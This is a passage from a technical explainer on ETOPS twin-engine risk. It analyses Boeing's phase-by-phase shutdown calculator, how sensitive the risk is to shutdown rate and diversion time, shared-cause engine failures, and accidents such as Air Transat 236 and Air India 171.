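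The GCAA uses a curve, but it also expects an engine type to have shown a rate of about 0.05 in service. At that rate, 2λ²t reaches the target of 3 × 10⁻⁹ with a diversion of only 36 minutes, so under this formula the engine would need improvements before it qualified for any ETOPS flight. The GCAA allows for this by counting the improvement it expects from corrective work.

### Boeing's phase-by-phase calculator

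EASA's formula uses one pair of shutdown rates for the whole flight and treats every shutdown as permanent. Boeing's *ETOPS IFSD risk calculator*, the US patent for Heinzerling's invention, drops both simplifications. Boeing argues that the usual equations exaggerate the risk, and says it hopes the calculator will encourage regulators to allow longer diversions.

The calculator divides a flight into five phases:

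- climb
- early cruise, within an hour of an airport
- the ETOPS phase, which begins and ends an hour from an airport
- late cruise, again within an hour of an airport
- descent

For each of the five phases of flight, the calculator multiplies three probabilities: that one engine shuts down during the phase, that the other stops before the aircraft lands, and that the crew cannot restart the first. The first shutdown can happen in only one phase, so the calculator adds the five results to get the probability of losing both engines during the flight.

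The rates come from one aircraft type that made about 1.5 million flights between July 2005 and June 2008. Its engines shut down 62 times in 15.4 million engine hours, or 0.004 times per 1,000 hours. Half of the shutdowns happened during climb, which lasts about 20 minutes of an average five-hour flight. The hourly rate in climb was therefore 7.4 times the overall rate, compared with 0.44 times in cruise and 1.6 times in descent. The cruise figure is close to EASA's factor of 0.5.

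Restarts matter because crews sometimes shut down an engine that can still run, in response to a false warning such as one for a fire or a clogged oil filter. Boeing calls a shutdown "hard" if the crew cannot safely restart the engine and run it at maximum continuous thrust for an extended period. In its data, 18 of the 23 cruise shutdowns were hard, as were 27 of the 31 in climb and all eight in descent.

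For cruise, the calculator multiplies by the hard fraction, 78 per cent, twice. A crew with only one engine left would not shut it down unnecessarily, so only hard shutdowns count for the second engine. If that engine stops, the crew will try to restart the first, and the attempt fails only if the first shutdown was also hard. Together these adjustments reduce the risk from cruise shutdowns by 39 per cent. The 78 per cent figure depends on just five restartable engines, so the true reduction could be quite different.

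The patent's default case is a 9.1-hour flight with a 180-minute limit. The ETOPS phase lasts 4.35 hours, and at the cruise rate of 1.76 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the chance of a first shutdown in that phase is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The calculator uses an average diversion of 2.1 hours, including 15 minutes for the descent. The chance that the second engine stops in that time is 6.6 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying these two chances together and by 0.78, the chance that the first engine will not restart, gives a 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of losing both engines for this phase. The same calculation for the other phases gives the following results.

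| Phase | Duration | Probability of losing both engines | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 20 minutes | 4.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 29% |
| Early cruise | 2 hours | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10% |
| ETOPS phase | 4.35 hours | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 47% |
| Late cruise | 2 hours | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9% |
| Descent | 25 minutes | 0.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4% |
| Whole flight | 9.1 hours | 16.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | |

More than half the calculated risk comes from shutdowns in phases that need no ETOPS approval. Per hour, a first shutdown during climb contributes about eight times as much risk as one during the ETOPS phase, even though the aircraft is close to an airport. EASA's formula cannot show this because it applies the cruise rate to the whole flight.

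The total agrees with Heinzerling's estimate of a cumulative risk on the order of 10⁻¹⁰. He compares it with an acceptable value of 10⁻⁹, but his figure is per flight and the regulatory limit is per flight hour. Dividing by 9.1 hours gives 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour, so the margin is larger than in his comparison.

For the same shutdown rate and a three-hour diversion, EASA's formula gives a risk of 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per flight hour. That is three and a half times the calculator's answer, so Boeing is right in this case that the simpler method gives a higher risk, but it is still about one sixteenth of EASA's stricter limit. The flight would pass easily on either method, mainly because its engines shut down so rarely.

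Restarts explain only part of the difference between the methods. Treating every shutdown as permanent would raise the calculator's answer from 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹. The assumed strain on the surviving engine matters more. Boeing doubles the cruise rate for that engine and calls this very conservative, because engine manufacturers put the true ratio close to one. EASA's two factors amount to multiplying the cruise rate by four. Allowing for restarts but using EASA's rate for the surviving engine at cruise would raise the answer to 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹.

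Boeing supports the lower ratio by pointing out that no such double shutdown has ever happened. The fleet it studied had 23 cruise shutdowns, which would have led to about 46 hours of flight on one engine if each diversion lasted two hours. Even if the strain had multiplied the cruise rate by a hundred, the chance of a second shutdown in those hours would have been less than one per cent. The absence of double shutdowns is therefore almost no evidence about whether the ratio is one, two or four.

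## How much the result changes with each input

An eight-hour flight with a three-hour diversion limit, on engines that shut down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, has a calculated risk of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. That is half of EASA's limit for diversions up to 180 minutes. Any input could be wrong, and some errors change the result far more than others. Each row of the table except the last changes only one input. EASA multiplies the overall shutdown rate by the "second-engine factor", normally 2, to allow for the strain on the surviving engine.

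| Input changed | New value | Risk per flight hour | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Shutdown rate λ, per 1,000 hours | 0.01 | 0.38 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.25 |
| | 0.04 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 |
| Diversion time t | 1 hour | 0.70 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.47 |
| | 2 hours | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 |
| | 4 hours | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.07 |
| Flight time T | 6 hours | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 |
| | 16 hours | 1.95 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 |
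| Second-engine factor | 1 | 0.75 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.5 |
| | 5 | 3.75 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 |
| λ and second-engine factor | 0.04 and 5 | 15 × 10⁻⁹ | 10 |

### The shutdown rate

Doubling the engine failure rate λ multiplies the risk by four. The risk is proportional to λ² because the calculation uses λ once for the engine that fails first and again for the engine that has to keep running. Estimating λ at half its true value therefore gives a quarter of the true risk. For small errors, the percentage error in the risk is about twice the percentage error in λ.

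Twins have become much safer as engines have improved, because the risk falls with the square of the shutdown rate. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) reports that before ETOPS the agency considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve, and that rates have since fallen to 0.01 or lower. Halving the rate cuts the risk by three-quarters. At 0.004, the rate in Boeing's data, the baseline risk would fall 25-fold to 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

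The same law magnifies the effect of chance on a small sample. The current US rule, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile in September 2026, normally requires 250,000 engine hours of world-fleet experience. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the average would be five shutdowns. If a regulator counts exactly five, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true averages that fit that count) runs from 1.6 to 11.7. The true rate could therefore be between 0.006 and 0.047 per 1,000 hours, and the baseline risk between 0.16 × 10⁻⁹ and 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. The top of that risk range is about 50 times the bottom and nearly three times EASA's limit.

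EASA normally asks for 100,000 engine hours from a new engine type. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the expected count is two, and the top of the range for the risk is almost 900 times the bottom. With Boeing's 62 shutdowns, the range is about 0.6 to 1.6 times the central estimate. Estimating the risk to within a factor of two, at the same level of confidence, takes about 32 shutdowns, which a fleet with a rate of 0.02 would be expected to have after 1.6 million engine hours.

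Using the world average failure rate also understates the risk if rates vary between aircraft, even when failures on each aircraft are independent. Suppose a tenth of the world fleet has a rate of 0.11 because of poor maintenance and the rest has a rate of 0.01. The average is 0.02, the same as the baseline. But the fleet's risk depends on the average of the squared rates, which is 3.25 times the square of the average, so the estimate would be too low by that factor. With a milder split, half the fleet at 0.01 and half at 0.03, the true risk would be 25 per cent higher than the estimate.

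Because the risk depends on the square of λ, it is also sensitive to errors in forecasts of λ. For approval up to 120 minutes, the FAA's *Appendix K*, part of the US design rules, allows a rate of up to 0.05, but if the rate is above 0.02, the manufacturer must list fixes that would bring it down to 0.02. On an eight-hour flight with a two-hour limit, reducing the rate from 0.05 to 0.02 would cut the calculated risk from 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. If the fixes reduced the rate only to 0.03, the risk would be 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, more than twice the forecast, even though λ had fallen by two-thirds of the planned amount.

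The choice of which hours to count has a small effect. Boeing asked the FAA to divide shutdowns by engine flight hours instead of engine hours, which include running time on the ground. The FAA refused because the industry already tracked engine hours and the method was well understood. If engines spend 5 per cent of their running time on the ground, dividing by engine hours understates the in-flight shutdown rate by 5 per cent, and the corrected risk is about 11 per cent higher.

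### Diversion time and flight time

When t is short compared with T, the risk rises almost in proportion to t. On a 20-hour flight, tripling the limit from one hour to three multiplies the risk by 2.7. On the eight-hour baseline flight, the same change slightly more than doubles it. Raising the limit there from three hours to four adds 7 per cent. The risk peaks at four hours because t(1 − t/T) is largest when t is half of T.

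The curve flattens because a longer limit leaves the aircraft less time at the full distance from an airport. On an eight-hour flight, it can spend six hours at that distance with a one-hour limit, but it reaches that distance only at the midpoint with a four-hour limit.

On its default flight of 9.1 hours, Boeing's calculator gives the same risk for any approved limit above about 169 minutes. For the part of the flight more than an hour from an airport, it calculates the average diversion time in two ways and uses the smaller result. The first depends on the length of that part of the flight and gives 2.1 hours. The second depends on the approved limit and gives 2.2 hours at 180 minutes. Raising the limit further increases only the second result, which the calculator does not use. This is reasonable, because a higher limit adds risk only if the airline uses it to fly farther from airports.

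A headwind, by contrast, lengthens the diversion from every point on the route without reducing the time the aircraft spends far from an airport, so the risk rises in proportion to the diversion time. A 50-knot headwind lengthens a three-hour diversion to 206 minutes. If every diversion met that wind, the baseline risk would rise by 14 per cent. Entering 206 minutes in the formula as a new limit understates the increase, giving less than 5 per cent.

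Flight time has a weaker effect on the risk per flight hour. Doubling T from eight hours to sixteen raises the risk by 30 per cent, and however long the flight, the risk would not exceed 1.6 times the baseline.

### The strain on the surviving engine

The risk is proportional to the second-engine factor, so raising the factor from 2 to 5 makes the risk 2.5 times as high. Unlike an error in λ, an error in this factor affects only one of the two steps.

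The factor is still very uncertain. EASA multiplies the overall shutdown rate by 2. Boeing doubles the cruise rate, which is equivalent to multiplying the overall rate by 0.88. The engine manufacturers think the strain makes almost no difference, which is equivalent to a factor of about 0.44. These three factors give baseline risks of 1.5, 0.66 and 0.33 × 10⁻⁹. The highest is four and a half times the lowest, even though the engines, the route and the number of shutdowns are the same in all three cases.

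No source proposes a factor of 5, but it is a useful pessimistic case. With a factor of 5 alone, the baseline flight exceeds EASA's limit by a quarter. If λ is also twice as high as estimated, the two errors multiply to give a risk of

4 × 2.5 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour,

ten times the baseline and five times the limit. Neither error would look absurd on its own. They might also occur together, since a type of engine with an undiscovered weakness could fail more often in normal use and tolerate sustained high thrust badly. Errors can partly cancel too. If λ were twice as high but the factor were 1, the risk would only double.

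### Trading reliability for distance

If the risk target is fixed and the diversion time is short compared with the flight, λ² × t must stay constant, so the permitted shutdown rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the diversion time. If the diversion time triples, the permitted rate must be divided by √3, or about 1.7. Halving the shutdown rate allows a diversion four times as long.

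This favours airlines, because a modest improvement in engines lets them fly over a much larger area of ocean. On a flight of fixed length, each extra hour of diversion time requires even less improvement as t approaches half of T. In comments that the FAA summarises, European regulators described their target for diversions above 180 minutes as a curve falling from 0.014 at three hours to 0.010 at ten. Scaling by the square root alone would require about 0.0077 at ten hours. EASA's formula for a 20-hour flight gives 0.0140 and 0.0100, which match both ends of the curve. This is good evidence that the European regulators based the curve on a flight of about that length.

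The Europeans offered their curve as an objection to the FAA's proposal of a flat 0.01 for all diversions above 180 minutes. The FAA kept the flat rate because it wanted other equipment, such as fire suppression, to determine the maximum diversion time, and it did not want to reassess the engines whenever a manufacturer asked for a longer one. On a 20-hour flight, the flat rate gives a risk of 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ for a three-hour diversion and 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour one. Measured by risk, the FAA's rule is therefore twice as strict as the European curve at three hours and equally strict at ten. However, an engine with a rate of 0.012 fails the FAA's rule even for a diversion of three and a half hours, although it would easily meet the formula's limit.

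### Per hour, per flight and per year

The safety target is a risk per flight hour. A passenger may care more about the risk per flight, and an airline about the risk to its fleet in a year. To illustrate shutdown rates, the FAA uses a fleet of 100 twins that each fly ten hours a day, which together makes 365,000 flight hours a year. If they all made baseline flights, the same risk could be expressed per flight hour, per flight, or per year for the whole fleet.

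| Unit | Conversion | Risk of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hour | | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 670 million |
| Flight | × 8 hours | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 83 million |
| Fleet-year | × 365,000 flight hours | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 1,800 |

These engines' risk per flight hour is half of EASA's limit, but comparing their risk per flight with that hourly limit would make it appear to be four times the limit. Boeing's patent makes the same comparison and so understates its own margin. The fleet-year figure describes the same engines on the same flights, although it sounds more alarming than the others.

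Flight hours and engine hours are also easy to confuse. The 365,000 flight hours are 730,000 engine hours. Shutdown rates are per engine hour, but the risk of losing both engines is per flight hour, so multiplying that risk by engine hours would double the answer to about 1 in 900 a year. The FAA's summary of the European curve gives the rates per 1,000 flight hours, although EASA's own chart uses engine hours. Anyone who took the FAA's wording literally would convert 0.010 to 0.005 per 1,000 engine hours. Because the risk depends on the square of the rate, the result would be a quarter of the correct value.

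The FAA makes a similar slip with sudden losses of cabin pressure. It cites an Airbus estimate of 3.5 per million flight hours, then restates it as 3.5 per million flights. The two rates are equal only if the average flight lasts one hour. For eight-hour flights, 3.5 per million hours is 28 per million flights.

The choice of unit can also change how large a difference looks. Doubling the flight time from the baseline of eight hours to sixteen raises the risk per flight hour by 30 per cent but the risk per flight by 160 per cent, because passengers are also exposed for twice as long.

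This matters when an airline asks for a longer limit so that it can fly a more direct route. On Boeing's example route, Buenos Aires to Auckland, the path gets shorter as the limit rises from 180 to 240 to 300 minutes. Boeing gives no flight times, but if raising the limit from 180 to 300 minutes cut the flight from fourteen hours to thirteen, the risk per flight hour would rise by 31 per cent and the risk per flight by 21 per cent, with the same engines. Passengers would take the same number of trips, so the risk per flight better describes how the change affects them.

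### Where better data helps most

An input is worth estimating more carefully if the result is sensitive to it, its value is uncertain and more data would reduce the uncertainty. Flight time and diversion time usually have little uncertainty, because an airline can work them out from its routes, its aircraft's speed and the wind. The risk also levels off as the diversion time approaches half the flight time.

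For an engine type with a handful of shutdowns, λ is the main uncertainty. After five shutdowns, chance alone leaves the risk uncertain by a factor of fifty from the bottom of the range to the top, compared with a factor of about four and a half from the competing second-engine factors. Every engine hour in the world fleet, including those on short routes over land, helps narrow the range for λ.

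For a mature engine, the second-engine factor may be the larger uncertainty. Measuring it directly would require tens of thousands of diversions after an engine shutdown, but a regulator can assume a high value and check whether the engine still passes. At Boeing's rate of 0.004, even a factor of 5 gives a baseline risk of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, one twentieth of EASA's limit for a three-hour diversion. At a rate of 0.02, the same factor puts the flight over the limit. As long as the two engines fail independently, measuring the shutdown rate therefore deserves the most effort, because a low and well-measured λ leaves room for large errors in the other inputs.

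## Checking whether the two engines fail independently

The calculation so far assumes that the two engines fail independently. That assumption fails when one cause can stop both engines, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on each. Shared causes are rare, but independent double failures are much rarer. If even one shutdown in several thousand has a shared cause, the true risk can be more than twice the calculated one.

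### How one failure can bring a second

Shared causes are the most obvious problem. Both engines burn fuel from the same delivery and fly through the same hail and flocks of birds, and the same people often maintain both on the same night. The pilots control them with adjacent levers and switches. A shared cause may stop both engines within a second of each other, or some time apart if oil or fuel is leaking.

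One engine can also damage the other. The *3rd Technical Report On Propulsion System and Auxiliary Power Unit* (2017), by the FAA and the American manufacturers' trade association, summarises serious engine events from 2001 to 2012. In one, an engine's fan broke up in cruise, and a cover came off and struck the neighbouring engine. In another, an engine fell off during take-off and hit the one beside it. Both aircraft had four engines, two on each wing. On a twin, the fuselage is between the engines, which makes such damage less likely but still possible.

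The crew may also respond to the first failure by stopping the wrong engine. The FAA's summaries include a twin jet that lost power in one engine as it lifted off, while the other was at idle for unexplained reasons. The aircraft stalled, killing 102 of the 103 people aboard. In a twin turboprop, the crew shut down one engine because of a false fire warning. The warning continued, so they shut down the other engine too.

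Finally, the surviving engine has to produce more thrust. EASA's second-engine factor of 2 only partly allows for this. The factor may be about right for an average engine, but it would be far too low if both engines had the same worn bearing and could barely sustain cruise thrust, because the second may fail soon after the crew increases its thrust.

### Adding shared causes to the formula

Let β be the fraction of first shutdowns whose cause also stops the other engine before landing. Nuclear engineers call this the beta-factor model. β also includes cases where one engine bursts and wrecks the other, since a single event stops both.

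In any flight hour, the chance of a first shutdown is 2λ. A fraction β of those shutdowns takes the second engine as well, which contributes 2λβ to the risk. In the rest, the second engine must fail for reasons of its own, and on a flight much longer than the diversion this contributes about 2λ²t. The total is

p ≈ 2λβ + 2λ²t = 2λ(β + λt)

Strictly, the independent term should be multiplied by 1 − β, but for small β this makes no practical difference.

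The two terms are equal when β = λt. With 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours and a three-hour diversion, that is

β = 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 3 = 6 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one shutdown in 17,000. If shared causes are more common than that, they contribute more risk than everything in the original calculation. On the eight-hour baseline flight, where the factor (1 − t/T) reduces the independent term, the crossover is lower still, at about one in 27,000.

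Diversion time appears only in the independent term. Suppose β is one in 10,000 and λ is 0.02 per 1,000 hours. Raising the diversion time from one hour to three triples the independent term, from 0.8 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The shared term stays at 4 × 10⁻⁹, so the total rises by only a third. In practice, β also rises a little with t, because a longer diversion gives a slow leak more time to stop the second engine. But birds, hail and bad fuel usually act within minutes, so for those causes it makes no difference whether the nearest airport is one hour away or three.

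Better engines also reduce the independent term more than the shared term. Halving λ cuts the independent term to a quarter but the shared term only to a half. The table shows this for a three-hour diversion and a β of one in 10,000.

| Shutdown rate per 1,000 engine hours | Shared term per flight hour | Independent term per flight hour | Shared causes as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (piston engines, 1952) | 50 × 10⁻⁹ | 375 × 10⁻⁹ | 12% |
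| 0.05 | 10 × 10⁻⁹ | 15 × 10⁻⁹ | 40% |
| 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 63% |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 77% |
| 0.004 (Boeing's data) | 0.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 89% |

Ignoring shared causes of failure would have been a small error for the piston engines of 1952, but it can leave out most of the risk for modern engines.

The table is also optimistic, because it holds β constant as engines improve. Stronger bearings and better turbine blades prevent shutdowns that affect one engine, but they don't prevent shutdowns caused by contaminated fuel. If engineers halved λ only by removing faults that affect single engines, shared shutdowns would make up twice as large a fraction of the remainder, so β would double and the shared term would not fall.

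### Air Safety Week's calculation

An article from about 2003 in the newsletter Air Safety Week, which Defense Daily carries, raised this objection to the American working group's report on ETOPS. Its figures came from Pierre Sprey, whom it called a statistical expert. The objection is sound, but the figures contain two mistakes.

The article assumed 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours and a three-hour diversion. It gave the probability of losing both engines to independent failures as 1.92 × 10⁻⁸ per hour of engine operation. With those values, the formula 2λ²t gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Multiplying that by eight hours, the flight length the article used elsewhere, gives exactly 1.92 × 10⁻⁸. The figure is therefore a probability per flight, and reading it as a rate per engine hour overstates the risk by a factor of 16.

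The article then supposed that one shutdown in 1,000 had a shared cause. It put the new probability at 32.019 × 10⁻⁶, which is 1,668 times the independent figure. An eight-hour flight by a twin takes 16 engine hours, so the chance of a first shutdown is 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. One thousandth of that is 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, a hundred times less than the main part of the printed figure. The printed figure fits a β of one in ten:

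0.1 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ + 1.92 × 10⁻⁸ = 32.019 × 10⁻⁶

This matches the article to all five digits. One in 1,000 is 0.1 per cent, so somebody probably entered 0.1 and forgot the "per cent".

With the stated β, the calculation is

0.001 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ + 1.92 × 10⁻⁸ = 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per flight,

or about one flight in 2.9 million. The correction removes 99 per cent of the printed risk, but the result is still some 18 times the independent one. Per flight hour it comes to 4.2 × 10⁻⁸, about 14 times EASA's limit for independent causes.

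A comparison with actual traffic would have exposed the error. Airlines were making about 1,000 ETOPS flights a day, and their engines were shutting down about 0.01 times per 1,000 hours. At those rates, a β of one in ten would have meant about six double shutdowns a year, too many to overlook, while a β of one in 1,000 would have meant about one every 17 years.

The article gave no evidence for the figure of one in 1,000. It used the figure to show that even a little dependence between the engine failures would substantially change the result, and the corrected arithmetic still shows this.

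It also argued that shared causes threaten a four-engine 747 as much as a twin. This weakens the advice in a FlightGlobal article of about the same date, which was that airlines worried about remote routes should choose aircraft with more engines. Extra engines protect very well against independent failures, but much less against a shared cause such as running out of fuel.

### The regulators' reply

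EASA accepts the premise and has itself attributed most engine-related accidents to causes other than independent failures, but it considers most of those causes not specific to ETOPS. On this view, shared causes of failure are a problem for aviation in general, and limiting diversion time is the wrong way to address them.

The formula supports much of this. A flock of geese at the end of a runway is as dangerous to a twin on a one-hour domestic flight as to one leaving for Honolulu, and keeping the second aircraft closer to airports later in its flight would not reduce that danger. If β were one in 1,000, losing both engines from any cause would account for about a seventh of EASA's overall target for fatal accidents, which is a large share but would not exceed the target on its own.

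The reply has two weaknesses. First, EASA publishes no figure for shared causes, so nobody can check the total. Second, a cause that is not specific to ETOPS can still have worse consequences on an ETOPS flight. An airliner can glide roughly 100 miles from cruising altitude, and there is often a runway within that distance over Europe but usually not in the mid-Pacific.

A shorter diversion limit would do little about this either. At 400 knots, an aircraft 60 minutes from an airport is 400 nautical miles away, far beyond gliding range. To protect passengers against a sudden loss of both engines, a regulator would have to keep twins within about 15 minutes of a runway. The same limit would have to apply to three- and four-engine aircraft if the cause could stop all of their engines.

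### Official counts of double power loss

The FAA's report counts how often aircraft lost power in more than one engine, by cause. An event is severe (hazard level 4 or 5) if, for example, somebody died, the aircraft was damaged beyond repair, or it had a lasting loss of all power in flight. The table covers aircraft with high-bypass turbofans, the type of engine on nearly all modern airliners.

| Cause of power loss in two or more engines, 2001–2012 | All events | Severe events |
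|---|---|---|
| Birds | 29 | 4 |
| Other environmental causes, such as ice and hail | 24 | 4 |
| Maintenance | 2 | 1 |
| Other or unknown | 50 | 6 |
| Running out of fuel | 6 | 6 |
| Contaminated fuel | 8 | 1 |
| Mismanaged fuel | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 125 | 22 |

These aircraft made 313.5 million flights in the twelve years. Suppose the average flight lasted two and a half hours, engines shut down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, and every diversion took an hour. If engines always failed independently, we would expect fewer than one flight to have lost both. The 22 severe events are therefore overwhelming evidence that engines do not always fail independently.

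Of the six severe events in the largest category, "other or unknown", only one is described in its summary as involving independent failures. In that event, a four-engine aircraft lost one engine during take-off and another at 600 feet, then crashed. Two other events involved wear in the throttle quadrant, the unit that holds the thrust levers for both engines. One involved a crew error, and another involved a flight outside the aircraft's permitted range of speeds and altitudes. The summary of the remaining event, in which an air force aircraft landed short, gives no cause.

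The label "independent" also needs some care. The FAA applies it to two turbine failures on a three-engine jet with an older type of engine. The first happened at 500 to 600 feet and the second five or six seconds later. Even if each engine failed once every 1,000 hours, the chance that one of the other two would fail by coincidence within six seconds of the first would be about 1 in 300,000. According to the summary, the engines were also poorly maintained and highly deteriorated. Different parts may have broken in each, but both engines had been neglected and both were under the strain of take-off.

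FlightGlobal noted in about 2003 that ETOPS flights had never had "both engines failing for unrelated reasons". That was encouraging, but the formula also predicts it. Even if airlines had made 1,000 eight-hour ETOPS flights every day since 1985, the expected number of such events at the baseline risk would be less than 0.1, so we can learn almost nothing about β from the clean record.

Most of the severe events happened close to an airport. Of the 15 not caused by fuel, 12 occurred during take-off, climb, descent or landing, and the phase of the other three is unclear from their summaries. One of the 12 is recognisably US Airways Flight 1549, which struck geese after leaving New York in January 2009 and landed on the Hudson River. The clustering of events near airports supports EASA's point that a diversion limit has little to do with most shared causes.

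The age of the aircraft and the kind of operator also matter. Only one of the same 15 events involved the two newest generations of engines. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodology* (2021), a review of the same data by regulators and manufacturers, found no double power losses from poor maintenance or similar operational failings among airlines flying under Part 121, the rules for US scheduled carriers. Losses of that kind happened on charter, ferry, training and other flights, so β, like λ, is an average over very different operators. The review ranked crew errors ahead of every kind of double power loss as a cause of severe events, and an informal look at accidents from 2013 to 2016 found nothing that changed its conclusions.

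The FAA says some of these counts are probably too low because minor events often go unreported. A separate summary attributes 19 of 42 severe events in revenue service to double power loss, but 15 of those 19 seem to be the 15 counted above, which include a ferry flight and the air force aircraft. Neither of those was in revenue service, so the correct number may be 17. The data are also old, but there is no later official count of this kind, since the FAA's *Engines and Propellers* page lists newer sets only for fires and burst discs.

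### Four double losses

On 5 May 1983, Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a three-engine Lockheed TriStar, was descending towards Nassau in the Bahamas when the oil pressure fell in one engine. The crew shut it down and turned back to Miami. Warnings then showed that the other two engines were also losing oil. The crew thought the gauges were faulty, because it seemed very unlikely that all three engines would lose oil at once. Both remaining engines stopped, and the aircraft glided down to about 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the engine they had shut down and landed at Miami. All 172 people aboard survived.

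The shared cause was that mechanics had fitted oil-system parts to all three engines without their rubber seals. If each engine shut down independently 0.05 times per 1,000 hours and landing took an hour, such an aircraft would lose all three engines about once in 2.7 trillion flight hours. The crew lost time to disbelief that would have been reasonable if the engines had been independent. The length of the diversion mattered on a scale of minutes, because an engine does not last long without oil. Landing at Nassau would probably have saved the other two engines, but a one-hour limit on diversions would have been no better than a three-hour one.

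Air Transat Flight 236, a twin-engine Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Toronto to Lisbon on 24 August 2001 when a fuel line on its right engine cracked. Mechanics had installed a hydraulic pump that did not match the engine, and one of the pump's pipes had rubbed against the fuel line. The crew saw that the right tank was emptying faster than the left but did not realise there was a leak, so they opened a valve that let fuel from the left tank flow to the right engine, where much of it escaped. They turned towards the Azores, and the right engine stopped about half an hour later. The left engine ran for another 13 minutes. The aircraft then glided for 19 minutes to an airfield on the island of Terceira, and all 306 people aboard survived.

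The leak affected only one engine until the crew connected the two fuel supplies. Diversion time mattered more clearly here than in the other three cases, because the left engine would still have been running on landing if the airfield had been about twenty minutes closer. According to the FAA's 2021 review, manufacturers have since revised their procedures so that crews consider a leak when one tank empties faster than the other.

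On 17 January 2008, British Airways Flight 38, a Boeing 777 from Beijing, was about two miles from the runway at Heathrow when its engines failed to deliver the thrust set by the automatic throttle. The right engine lost thrust at about 720 feet, and the left followed seven seconds later. The aircraft came down short of the runway, and all 152 people aboard survived. British investigators concluded that ice had built up in the fuel system during the long, cold flight, then broke loose when fuel flow increased and blocked the heat exchangers that supplied fuel to both engines.

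Both engines had been drawing equally cold fuel for the same number of hours, and the aircraft needed more thrust from both at the same moment. Diversion time did not matter, because the aircraft was already landing. The accident would not have raised λ either, because both engines kept running at reduced thrust, which EASA does not count as a shutdown. A perfect shutdown record would therefore not have ruled out this weakness.

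Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed shortly after leaving Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. India's accident investigators said in their preliminary report that the fuel switches for both engines moved to cutoff about three seconds after lift-off, one second apart (Hindustan Times, *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?*, 2026). The engines had been running normally, samples of the airport's fuel were satisfactory, and there was no sign of a bird strike. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. Within 14 seconds both switches were back in run and the engines had begun to restart, but the aircraft was too low for them to recover in time.

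Investigators have not established why the switches moved. In July 2026 a minister told the Indian parliament that an examination at the manufacturer's plant had found nothing abnormal in the switches or their locking mechanism (ETV Bharat, *Air-India Flight Crash*, 2026). Work on the rest of the thrust control module was continuing. On 18 November the government told India's Supreme Court that the investigation was nearly complete, but Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) says no date has been set for the final report. The pilots' federation has asked investigators to examine an electrical fire on the same aircraft in 2022, though it does not claim that the fire caused the crash.

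Two unrelated shutdowns would almost never happen one second apart, so both engines very probably lost their fuel supply for the same reason, whether human, mechanical or electrical. Diversion time did not matter because the aircraft had only just left the runway.

### How large is β?

The FAA's counts allow a rough estimate of β. If flights averaged two and a half hours on two engines, and the engines shut down 0.01 times per 1,000 hours, the high-bypass fleet had about 16,000 shutdowns between 2001 and 2012. Dividing the 17 to 19 severe double losses in revenue service by that number gives a β of between 1 in 800 and 1 in 900. Including every recorded event, however brief the loss of power, would raise it to about 1 in 125.

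The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because the flight length is a guess, some of the aircraft had three or four engines, and a few of the events, like the one at Heathrow, involved no shutdown. But even 1 in 2,500 would be far above the crossover of 1 in 17,000, so shared causes are clearly the greater danger over the flight as a whole. Sprey's assumption of 1 in 1,000 also looks reasonable.

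The answer is less clear for the part of the flight that ETOPS rules govern. If 40 per cent of shutdowns happen in cruise, the fleet had about 6,000 cruise shutdowns. Air Transat 236 alone would then put β in cruise at about 1 in 6,000. With EASA's separate rates for the two engines, the crossover in cruise for a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000 at this lower shutdown rate. The estimate of β is above the crossover, which again suggests that shared causes are the larger risk, but a single event is very thin evidence. The 95 per cent confidence interval around a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, which would allow any β between roughly 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 250,000, so independent failures might still be the larger risk in mid-ocean.

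The record of one engine type cannot show that β is low enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that β is below 1 in 17,000, a fleet would need about 50,000 shutdowns without a double loss. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, that would take 2.5 billion engine hours. Boeing's data include 62 shutdowns, and a fleet with that many and no double loss could rule out only a β above about 5 per cent. Since regulators cannot measure β closely enough for any one aircraft, they have to look for particular shared causes and remove them, for example by not letting the same mechanic work on both engines.

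## Using the result to grant, limit or reduce a diversion time

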